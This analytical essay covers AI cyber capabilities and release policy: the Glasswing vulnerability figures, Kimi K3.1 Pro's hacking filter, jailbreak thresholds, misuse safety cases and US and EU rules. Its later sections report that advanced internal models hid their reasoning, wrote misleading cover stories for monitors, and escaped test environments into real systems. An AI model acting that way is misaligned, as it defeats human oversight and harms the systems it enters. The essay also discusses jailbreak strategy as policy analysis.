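Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. The model often overestimated severity, but it was accurate enough about whether flaws existed to be very useful.

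Repairs went far more slowly. By May 22, open-source maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws of all severities. That implies maintainers had fixed about 22 (2%) of the 1,066 less serious flaws, so they were at least starting with the worst. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

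The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had already responded to the complaint about patching, saying that developers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it and that much of that time remained. It put the average repair time for a serious flaw at two weeks, though that average presumably leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

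Mozilla's experience favours Anthropic on the model's superiority, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The browser version changed along with the model, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. The complaint about openness has held up better. Anthropic published a ledger of its disclosures in May and then didn't update it for about three months, according to Garrity (2026), who tracks the project for the security company VulnCheck.

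The totals had grown much larger by October. Reuters reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only a limited number of partners answered its survey. That estimate may be too high, since partners with a lot to report had more reason to answer.

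None of these figures measures how many attacks the project prevented. When Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission, a wider programme for defenders, it admitted that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody writes a patch and users install it.

### Unequal protection and leaked access

Glasswing protected some organisations before others. In June, when about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them. Anthropic argues that the partners maintain software everyone else uses, so a repair to Firefox protects a school as well as a bank. This is a good argument for shared software, but such repairs don't help a hospital that has a badly configured network or runs a program written only for its own use.

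The companies also gained commercial power. Security firms used to compete on talent and data, and now also compete on access to models, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out. A firm that Anthropic turns down may lose customers to a rival that got in. The US government helps vet the top tier, which answers the complaint that a private company decides alone. But this will hardly reassure a European power company, which now also needs a foreign government's approval. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually run such projects. That body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, which would be an improvement even if it turned down the same applicants.

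Vetting can also fail. On the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, a small group of outsiders reached Mythos Preview by guessing its web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information that hackers had taken from another company. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for attacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no effect on its core systems.

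The outsiders seem to have acted out of curiosity, which was lucky. A leak becomes more likely as more organisations get access. If each has a 1% chance of leaking access in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. The 1% is invented, but a programme with hundreds of members should expect leaks and plan for them.

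Still, a developer can end a leak of access by cancelling an account, changing an address or switching the model off. The 2026 leak would have been far worse if the group had obtained the weights. Only one of the misuse cases that Anthropic described from December 2025 to August 2026 involved a Fable or Mythos model, and in that case a competitor was copying the model's answers.

### Publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro

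Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor who uses the model. If it later publishes a version that resists a new jailbreak, the old copies still work. Forkast notes that people can copy the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and run them on machines with no internet connection. A model that size needs expensive computers, so a teenager can't run it on a laptop, but a criminal company can rent the hardware.

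Moonshot therefore tried to make the model itself less dangerous. Before releasing K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the reinforcement learning exercises, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score. Baptista (2026) reported this for Reuters in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), InternetUA's summary of that reporting, describes a test in which the model had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. A version trained without the precautions scored 90.5%, and the release version scored 81%.

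*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33%. Without filtering, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, since it could have announced the filtering for good publicity and left out the scores. But it still released a model far better at hacking than its previous one.

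The practical effect depends on the attack. Suppose the scores are the chances of completing one step. An attack that needs ten steps in a row, with one try at each, succeeds 37% of the time with the unfiltered model and 12% with the filtered one, which is a worthwhile reduction. But if the attacker can retry and the tries are independent, two tries with the filtered model, at 81% each, succeed more often than one with the unfiltered model at 90.5%. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can keep retrying without a provider counting the failures or closing the account.

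Progress between the two models also gives a rough estimate of the delay from filtering. Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July and K3.1 Pro about 14 weeks later. The unfiltered score rose by about four points a week over that period, so 9.5 points amount to between two and three weeks of progress. The delay may be longer, because the last points on a test are usually the hardest to gain, but it is unlikely to be a year.

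The filtering probably did so little for two reasons. First, hacking consists largely of ordinary programming skills, such as reading code closely and working out what happens when something goes wrong, and Moonshot wanted to keep those. Second, the filtering may have come too late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the models' sizes that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If K3 had already learned about hacking from its original data, leaving such material out of the later stages couldn't remove that knowledge. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a developer could achieve by filtering from the start.

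Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would raise the absolute ceiling of hacking ability. This is a much weaker commitment than it sounds, because the ceiling may already include Mythos. If it does, Moonshot could publish an open model almost as good at hacking as Mythos and still meet its aim. Criminals who could never have passed Anthropic's checks would then have most of Mythos's hacking ability without any safeguards.

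The company also argued that open models help security, because they let more organisations check their own software. A hospital that Anthropic turned down can run K3.1 Pro on its own machines, keep its data private and know that no government can switch the model off. These are real advantages. Cutting the model's hacking skills also reduces them, because defenders need the same skills to test a network.

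### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Filtering has worked better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology from training data with an automated filter that needed little compute. They then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on ordinary data. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about dangerous biology and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

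The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back, as an attacker with the weights would. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Models protected by earlier methods withstood less than a tenth as much, because those methods suppress knowledge that the model still has, whereas a filtered model has to learn it.

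But when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing dangerous facts in the prompt, the filtered models could still use them, so a filtered model with a search engine may recover much of what the filter removed. The models they tested were also small, and a much larger one may work out some of the missing facts from the chemistry and biology left in its training data.

Later tests on models that read biological sequences instead of text were less encouraging. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on 110 viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting the sequences of viruses it hadn't seen, and gained a slight ability to identify coronavirus mutations that evade the immune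 system. The further training restored only part of the ability, but the dataset was small and anyone can download such genomes. In October 2026 the UK institute tested protein models and likewise found that filtering worked but that further training could sometimes undo it.

Filtering therefore suits knowledge that is rare, factual and hard to rediscover, such as instructions for growing a particular virus. It does not suit breaking into computers, because a model that writes good software can try an attack, read the error message and improve. Filtering is still the only safeguard in this section that stays with every copy of the weights, so it is worth doing in biology even if a well-funded laboratory could reverse it.

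### How far behind open models are

Anthropic can keep Mythos from criminals only until they can download something as good. How long that takes depends on what people measure.

| Measure | Apparent lag |
|---|---|
| Popular benchmarks, from Fable 5's launch to the release of Kimi K3's weights | About 6½ weeks |
| The UK institute's hacking tests | About 4 months |
| Anthropic's forecast in June of when many rivals would match Mythos Preview | 8 to 14 months after its launch |

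The shortest figure is the least reliable. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, but developers know these benchmarks and can train for them. The UK institute tested K3's hacking ability and found that it trailed the leading closed models. Anthropic's forecast of six to twelve months from June is probably too long for this purpose, because it concerned many companies, and criminals need only one to publish its weights.

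Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. The lower end comes from tests and the upper end from the early part of Anthropic's forecast. With that lag, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the UK institute's hardest simulated network, came out in mid-November, so an open equivalent could arrive between March and July 2027.

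The lag could shrink if companies copy closed models. According to Forkast, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had secretly trained on answers from Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Fable 5 had been available to the public for only about two and a half weeks when Moonshot announced K3, which left little time for it to contribute much. But if copying explains part of K3's ability, developers can use a closed model to train open competitors as soon as it goes on sale, and limiting access to vetted users may delay those developers as well as attackers.

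Governments could lengthen the lag. InternetUA, citing Reuters, reports that in October China proposed export controls on technology that uses AI to write malware, with limits on tools that find flaws automatically. The effect on open models would depend on whether the final rules treat publishing weights as an export.

### Using the time

Four months is a short time for fixing software flaws. A developer that takes the customary 90 days has to learn of a flaw in the first month to have a patch ready before an open model can find the same flaw. Users then have at most a month to install the patch, and may have no time at all. Flaws discovered after the first month will still be unpatched when an open model can find them, unless the developer works faster.

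That is a reason to use less of the head start for finding flaws and more for fixing them. Anthropic has begun to do this. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos to write patches and to check new code before releasing it, and the company has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Paying maintainers might do more good than giving them credits, because too few people have time to review patches. If maintainers can't fix every flaw, they should start with those that an attacker can reach from the internet in widely used software, because attackers will probably point an open model at those first.

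Some protections don't depend on patches, so they work against flaws that nobody has found yet. Anthropic recommends the long-standing practices of requiring a second proof of identity at login, setting up networks securely from the start and keeping thorough logs.

Developers should also widen vetted access as open models catch up. In April, when attackers had nothing comparable, giving Mythos Preview to a thousand more security teams would have increased the risk of a leak. Once an open model can do the same work, a leak adds little to what attackers can do, while defenders still waiting for approval are at a disadvantage. Anthropic's expansion from about 50 organisations to 200, and then to anyone who qualifies for one of three tiers, roughly follows this logic. Price also matters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting rate of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million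 output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

Power stations and waterworks will need the most help. Their control systems often run for decades, and operators can't easily shut them down to install an update. Replacing the equipment could take years, even if a model found every flaw quickly. In October, Anthropic started a programme for critical infrastructure that sends engineers to work on site with the people who defend these systems.

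## When a known jailbreak should stop a release

Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale in June 2026, and back on sale in July, while saying that people would find more jailbreaks. Whether that was acceptable depends on when a known jailbreak should stop a release, and there are four main views. The strictest is that any working jailbreak should stop it. A more lenient view is that only a universal jailbreak should. Others would decide by how much risk remains with all the safeguards in place. And some people think companies shouldn't release, or even train, models above some level of ability, because no safeguard is good enough for such models.

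### Any working jailbreak

Hardly anyone defends this rule outright, but US officials came close when they reportedly demanded that Anthropic block jailbreaks before releasing Fable 5 again. In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" around the safety and security of AI (Fortune, 2026). A company could hardly give such a guarantee for a model it knew how to jailbreak, though Türk wasn't speaking about jailbreaks in particular.

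The rule is simple to apply. If a tester gets a forbidden answer from the model, the release stops, so nobody has to trust the developer's opinion of how narrow the technique is. The rule would have quickly settled the dispute over Amazon's report.

Anthropic objected in June that this standard would halt all new releases. That is probably true, but it doesn't by itself make the standard wrong. If every restaurant on a street has rats, an inspector who closes only one is being unfair, but could fix that by closing the others. Anthropic has a good argument against being singled out. The same argument works against the standard itself only if halting all releases would be worse than allowing them, which some of the company's own staff doubt.

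A better objection is that the rule applies regardless of what a jailbreak unlocks. By Anthropic's account, even its small Haiku model could write the demonstration code in Amazon's report. Withdrawing Fable 5 because of that code wouldn't stop an attacker from getting it from Haiku. To be consistent, the government would also have to withdraw Haiku and every other model that someone has jailbroken, however little it can do.

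The rule also rewards companies for testing less. Suppose one company tests its safeguards for a week and finds nothing, while another tests for three months and finds five narrow jailbreaks. Only the second would have to stop its release, though its model is probably the safer of the two.

### Only a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's June statement treated narrow and universal jailbreaks differently, but the company didn't promise to withdraw Fable 5 if someone found a universal one. It expected people eventually would, and planned to make universal jailbreaks very hard to produce.

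It makes sense to treat universal jailbreaks differently, because a novice with a long project needs help at nearly every step. But a rule based only on whether a jailbreak is universal could stop the release of a weak model whose jailbreak unlocks very little, or allow the release of a very capable one whose narrow jailbreak might reveal a single flaw in the software that runs a power grid.

The result also depends heavily on who does the testing. Every model would have failed in 2025 if a regulator had asked the UK institute to look for universal jailbreaks, but a model could have passed if the regulator had relied on a bounty like Anthropic's first one, which turned up no universal jailbreak. A rule of this kind needs to specify how hard the testers must look, which makes it a rule about how much effort an attack takes.

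Anthropic also makes a better argument in its statement, that the safeguards brought Fable 5's risk down to about that of models already on the market. If so, withdrawing the model would have made the public little safer. The weakness of this comparison is that the models already on the market may be too dangerous themselves, but it at least concerns the amount of risk, which neither of the simple rules measures.

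### The risk that remains

No safeguard can be perfect, so a rule against releasing any model that can be jailbroken would ban every release. But the impossibility of perfect safeguards can't justify releasing a model either, because it applies equally to a model that plans holidays and one that can shut down a power grid. Anyone who wants to allow some releases and forbid others has to say how much risk is too much.

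Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that developers justify a release with a safety case showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". The paper takes the term "safety case" from a British defence standard, where it means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. For a weak model, developers can argue that it can't do serious harm. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the argument has to rest on the safeguards.

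Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out what such an argument might look like. It must show that the model, with its safeguards, adds no more than a threshold *T* of expected harm, measured for example in deaths or dollars a year. They consider attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

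The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need to make. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester relating hours spent to the number of requests answered.

Repeatedly closing testers' accounts would slow the search for jailbreaks, so the developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks.

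The developer then has to convert hours into risk. Let *p*_pre(*t*) be the chance that an attacker succeeds after working for a time *t* with an unguarded model, let *Q* be the number of requests the attacker makes per unit of time, and let *E*(*r*) be the extra time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards. The chance of success with the safeguards in place, *p*_post, then satisfies

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*).

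Attackers make the same progress but reach each point later, and some will give up before they get there. Clymer and colleagues average the chance that an attempt succeeds over the lengths of time that attackers are willing to spend. They multiply by the expected number of attempts a year and the expected damage from a success, then subtract the risk that would exist if nobody had released the model.

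Suppose an attacker is willing to work for six months, and each month raises the chance of success by one percentage point with an unguarded model and by a tenth of a percentage point with no model.

| What the attacker faces | Chance of success after six months | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.6% | None |
| A model without safeguards | 6% | 5.4 points |
| Two days of jailbreaking for every day of work | 2% | 1.4 points |
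| A month spent finding one universal jailbreak | 5% | 4.4 points |

Safeguards that require a new effort for each request remove about three-quarters of what the model adds. If a single universal jailbreak gets past them, the attacker loses only the month it took to find, or not even that month if someone else publishes it. The calculation therefore gives universal jailbreaks extra weight without a separate rule.

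### What happens after launch

Clymer and colleagues treat the safety case as ongoing. The red team keeps searching for jailbreaks after launch, including on the black market, and the developer promises to correct the problem within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. The developer may repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

To test whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the yearly risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices who began a project on the day of the jailbreak still had a lot of work to do. On this account, a developer needn't end a release immediately after a universal jailbreak, but has a limited time to respond.

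The deadline works only if an attack takes longer than the deadline allows. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too long if a jailbroken model could help someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave fast attacks as an open problem. That was reasonable in May 2025, when they were thinking mainly of projects that take weeks or months. In hacking, fast attacks have since become the main problem. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, took just over five hours in its fastest run through the UK institute's hardest simulated network.

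They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Some of its assumptions are false, they say, but a developer can compensate by choosing cautious figures. It assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed, but news of a working jailbreak might attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The example also covers only novices, so a government worried about foreign spies would need another one.

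Another premise is that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Part of the evidence offered for this in 2025 was that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That evidence is harder to rely on now, because sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A model that deceives its monitors won't necessarily help a novice build a weapon, but a developer can no longer fully trust the test results.

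### Twenty million dollars or twenty billion

A simpler version of the calculation shows how much the result depends on the size of the harm. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to use a model for something catastrophic. Safeguards and monitoring stop all but 2%, so 20 attempts get the model's help. That help raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, which adds 0.02 successes a year, or one every fifty years on average. With the same safeguards, the expected harm is $20 million a year if a success does $1 billion of harm, and $20 billion a year if it does $1 trillion.

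The other side of the comparison is the extra benefit of releasing the model to the public. This is less than the model's whole value, because people who can't have it will use an older one, and security teams may be able to get it through a vetted programme. Many of the flaws that Mythos found, for instance, would have turned up without a public release. Suppose the extra benefit is $5 billion a year. The release then breaks even if a success does $250 billion of harm, so it is clearly worthwhile at $1 billion and not worthwhile at $1 trillion.

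Even where the benefits and harms of a release balance, a government could reasonably refuse to allow it. The company and its customers get most of the benefit, while strangers suffer much of the harm. And a country can absorb a loss of $20 billion a year for fifty years far more easily than a loss of $1 trillion in a week, although the totals are the same.

All the figures in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to get. A developer can count the attackers it catches but not the ones it misses, so it knows neither the number of attempts nor the share that succeed. Red-teaming gives some idea of that share, but red-teamers have different skills, motives and fears from criminals.

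The share of attempts that succeed also changes suddenly. If a universal jailbreak circulates for one month and lets half of all attempts through, the average for the year rises from 2% to 6%, and the expected harm triples.

The added chance of success is even harder to measure because it is so small. If 3,000 volunteers tried a harmful project with the model's help and all of them failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as 0.1%. Nobody will run that experiment with real weapons, so researchers test parts of the task and ask experts to guess the rest.

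Past losses are a poor guide to the average harm from a success, because a few very large disasters can account for most of it. If 99 successes in 100 cost $100 million each and the other costs $1 trillion, the average is about $10 billion. But there is a 60% chance that a sample of 50 successes would include only $100 million ones, and an estimate based on that sample would be a hundred times too low.

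If the number of attempts, the share that get through and the added chance of success are each ten times higher than the developer thinks, the $20 million becomes $20 billion. An error that large would overwhelm almost any estimate of the benefits. This is a serious weakness in deciding by remaining risk, because a company that wants to release a model can usually find plausible inputs that allow it. Writing the inputs down still has some value, because people can see which one they disagree about and sometimes test it.

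### A limit on ability

Mills reported in November 2026, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say the companies should stop training new models.

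A few have said similar things in public. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

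The worked example supplies an argument for their position. If a successful attempt does $1 trillion of harm, the safeguards have to stop 99.5% of attempts for the expected harm to fall to the assumed $5 billion of benefits. To be 95% confident that they do, testers would have to see about 600 serious, independent attempts all fail. If the harm is $10 trillion, the safeguards have to stop 99.95% of attempts, and testers would have to see about 6,000 fail, which is six times as many attempts as the real attackers in the example make in a year. Beyond some level of harm, no affordable amount of testing can show that the safeguards are good enough, even if they are.

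This argument depends on public release bringing the same benefits however capable the model is. A model able to do $10 trillion of harm might also cure diseases, which would justify releasing it with weaker safeguards. But most of those benefits don't require public access, because a hospital or laboratory could use the model through a programme for vetted users.

A limit also needs a definition. In its report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum points out that an advanced ability today may be routine defensive practice later, so a fixed limit would soon forbid things that everybody can already do. Companies may also reconsider a limit when they reach it. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "critical", the company's highest level of cyber risk. Two weeks later it said that Astra had reached that level and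 would soon be on general release, with the most powerful hacking abilities initially reserved for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Reserving those abilities may have been sensible, but it means that OpenAI responded to its highest risk level by restricting the release rather than stopping it.

Anthropic was more confident that summer. It said its most capable models wouldn't require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

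Competition is the most common reason for not stopping a release. Fortune (2026) quoted an insider, Marks, as saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. That fear has some basis, because if a rival will release an equally capable model in two months, a company that holds back prevents only two months of harm. But every company can make this argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, none of them stops, even if all would prefer to. The argument supports a common rule better than it justifies any particular release.

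A common rule would have to cover more than American companies. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argued after the launch of Mythos Preview that restricting one model only delays the danger, and that safeguards can work as a strategy only if every model with dangerous abilities has them, including open models from China. That would take both regulation and negotiation with China. If open models follow four to eight months behind closed ones, a limit that binds only American companies delays the danger by about that long.

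### Models that never leave the company

A company could keep its best models for its own use instead of stopping work, and Mills reports that staff at both companies are debating this. Anthropic already does this on a smaller scale. In August, it described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release the model and described it as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell.

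Criminals can't jailbreak a model they have no access to. The company could still sell products built on it for fields such as science or mathematics, much as it already sells code scans by Mythos 5 without giving customers the model.

But jailbreaks are only one of the dangers. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems without permission, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The models were unreleased, and no outsider had jailbroken them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

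If that is right, a rule about releases comes too late for the most capable models. Companies would still have an incentive to use a powerful model to build its successor without releasing it, because doing so gives them a lead over everyone else. Outsiders would then have less chance to notice what is going wrong. Calling for a halt to training is more consistent than calling only for a halt to releases, but a halt to training is much harder to enforce.

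### What the rules demand

None of the laws or company policies compared here requires safeguards that nobody can jailbreak. Most concern what a developer must publish or test, and few let anyone outside the company stop a release.

| Rule | Main demand | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | No regulator approves releases |
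| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No regulator approves releases |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No regulator approves releases |
| EU code of practice and AI Act | Release only if the developer finds the risk acceptable | The developer, then the European Commission |
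| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Voluntary early access for the government | Nobody, under the order itself |
| Developers' own frameworks | Stronger safeguards above a set level of ability | The developer, on its own evidence |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Outside evaluation of models | A federal court, on proof of imminent catastrophe |

The state laws rely mostly on transparency. New York's covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California's also protects whistleblowers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers. A company could comply with all three laws while selling a model with a known universal jailbreak, provided it had described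 its safeguards honestly and reported any serious incident. An auditor might criticise the decision to release the model but couldn't block it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to basing the decision on remaining risk. Developers who sign it promise to set out in advance how much risk they will accept, and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risk to be within that limit. The code requires safeguards to resist jailbreaking sufficiently, but doesn't specify how many hours they must withstand attack or what success rate is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is binding, and it allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine one that refuses.

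The American order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has less force. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. That part of the order explicitly does not authorise requiring a licence or permit to release a model. The government therefore had to use export controls to take Fable 5 offline, which didn't require it to explain its evidence to the company.

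Outsiders also can't check what the voluntary process looks for, because the White House decided not to publish the framework (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A person familiar with it told Fortune (2026) that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the two terms that reportedly determine which closed models it covers. A developer reading it would therefore struggle to tell which models are covered, let alone which jailbreaks matter.

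SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has completed more than 40 assessments, sometimes on versions with weakened safeguards. Testing weakened versions is the right way to find out what a model can do after a successful jailbreak, but a decision about release also requires knowing how hard the jailbreak would be, which these tests don't measure.

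Businesses have asked for more predictable rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned in the same article that companies might game whatever benchmarks the rules used. Both are right, which is one reason to let officials vary the tests while keeping the standard of proof fixed.

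### The developers' own thresholds

Companies' frameworks mostly start from ability. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a threshold based on risk measures the right thing but is hard to apply reliably, because nobody can estimate future risks well. Ability is easier to test. Its comparison of members' cyber thresholds, as of January 2026, shows how differently they draw the line:

- Amazon's applies when a model helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them, beyond what public tools allow.
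- Google DeepMind's applies when a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".
- One of Meta's applies when a model can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help.
- OpenAI's "critical" level applies when a model can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself.

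A model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on a simulated company network with no planted way in, which looks a lot like what Meta describes, but OpenAI's definition requires more. Google DeepMind's definition is the closest to the expected-harm calculation and has the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide how much harm is "severe". The Forum says that words such as "significant" leave developers to use their own judgement.

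Crossing a threshold usually obliges the company to add safeguards, but the thresholds don't specify how many hours those safeguards must withstand an expert, or what the company must do after a universal jailbreak appears. So the frameworks are much clearer about when a jailbreak would be dangerous than about when one should stop a release. Since the developer runs the tests, interprets the results and earns the revenue, it is badly placed to be the only judge of whether to release the model.

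### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation and wrote that "the risks are clearly here", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

Under the bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.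 Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Under these terms, the government would almost certainly have lost its case against Fable 5 in June. It had a report of a few known flaws, some demonstration code, and officials' fears about what else the technique might do. Many people would call that a good result, but the word "imminent" would also protect much more dangerous releases. In the worked example, a model that adds a 2% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster causes $20 billion of expected harm a year. A judge would probably not call a disaster expected once in fifty years imminent. The bill would work well against an attack already in preparation but poorly against a small chance of an enormous loss, which is the main reason to worry about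 jailbreaks of very capable models.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The main complaints in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) are that Anthropic's version sets no standards or licences for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and makes it much harder to block a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

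Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft would require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model on sale. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now. The federal government couldn't make up for this with stronger rules, because the draft doesn't let the Commerce Department set a standard for what counts as safe.

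Hashim credits the draft for its provisions on company security, models that escape control and AI that automates AI research. He also understands why Anthropic would want protection from officials after the government took the company's main product offline with a few hours' notice. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical, saying that the company feared rules enforced against itself more than a government unable to enforce them against anyone.

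Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put existing proposals into the legal form a few congressional offices had wanted to see, and that it didn't include everything the company wanted. He promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would settle for.

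The draft treats blocking a model as a single decision that needs strong evidence. In June, officials had weak evidence and thought they had little time. A law could let the government suspend a model for a week or two on modest evidence, provided it immediately showed that evidence to the company and to independent testers. Any longer suspension would be left to a court, which would weigh the size of the possible harm and its probability. Developers would lose some sales to false alarms, but they would know how long a suspension could last and what they had to disprove to end it.
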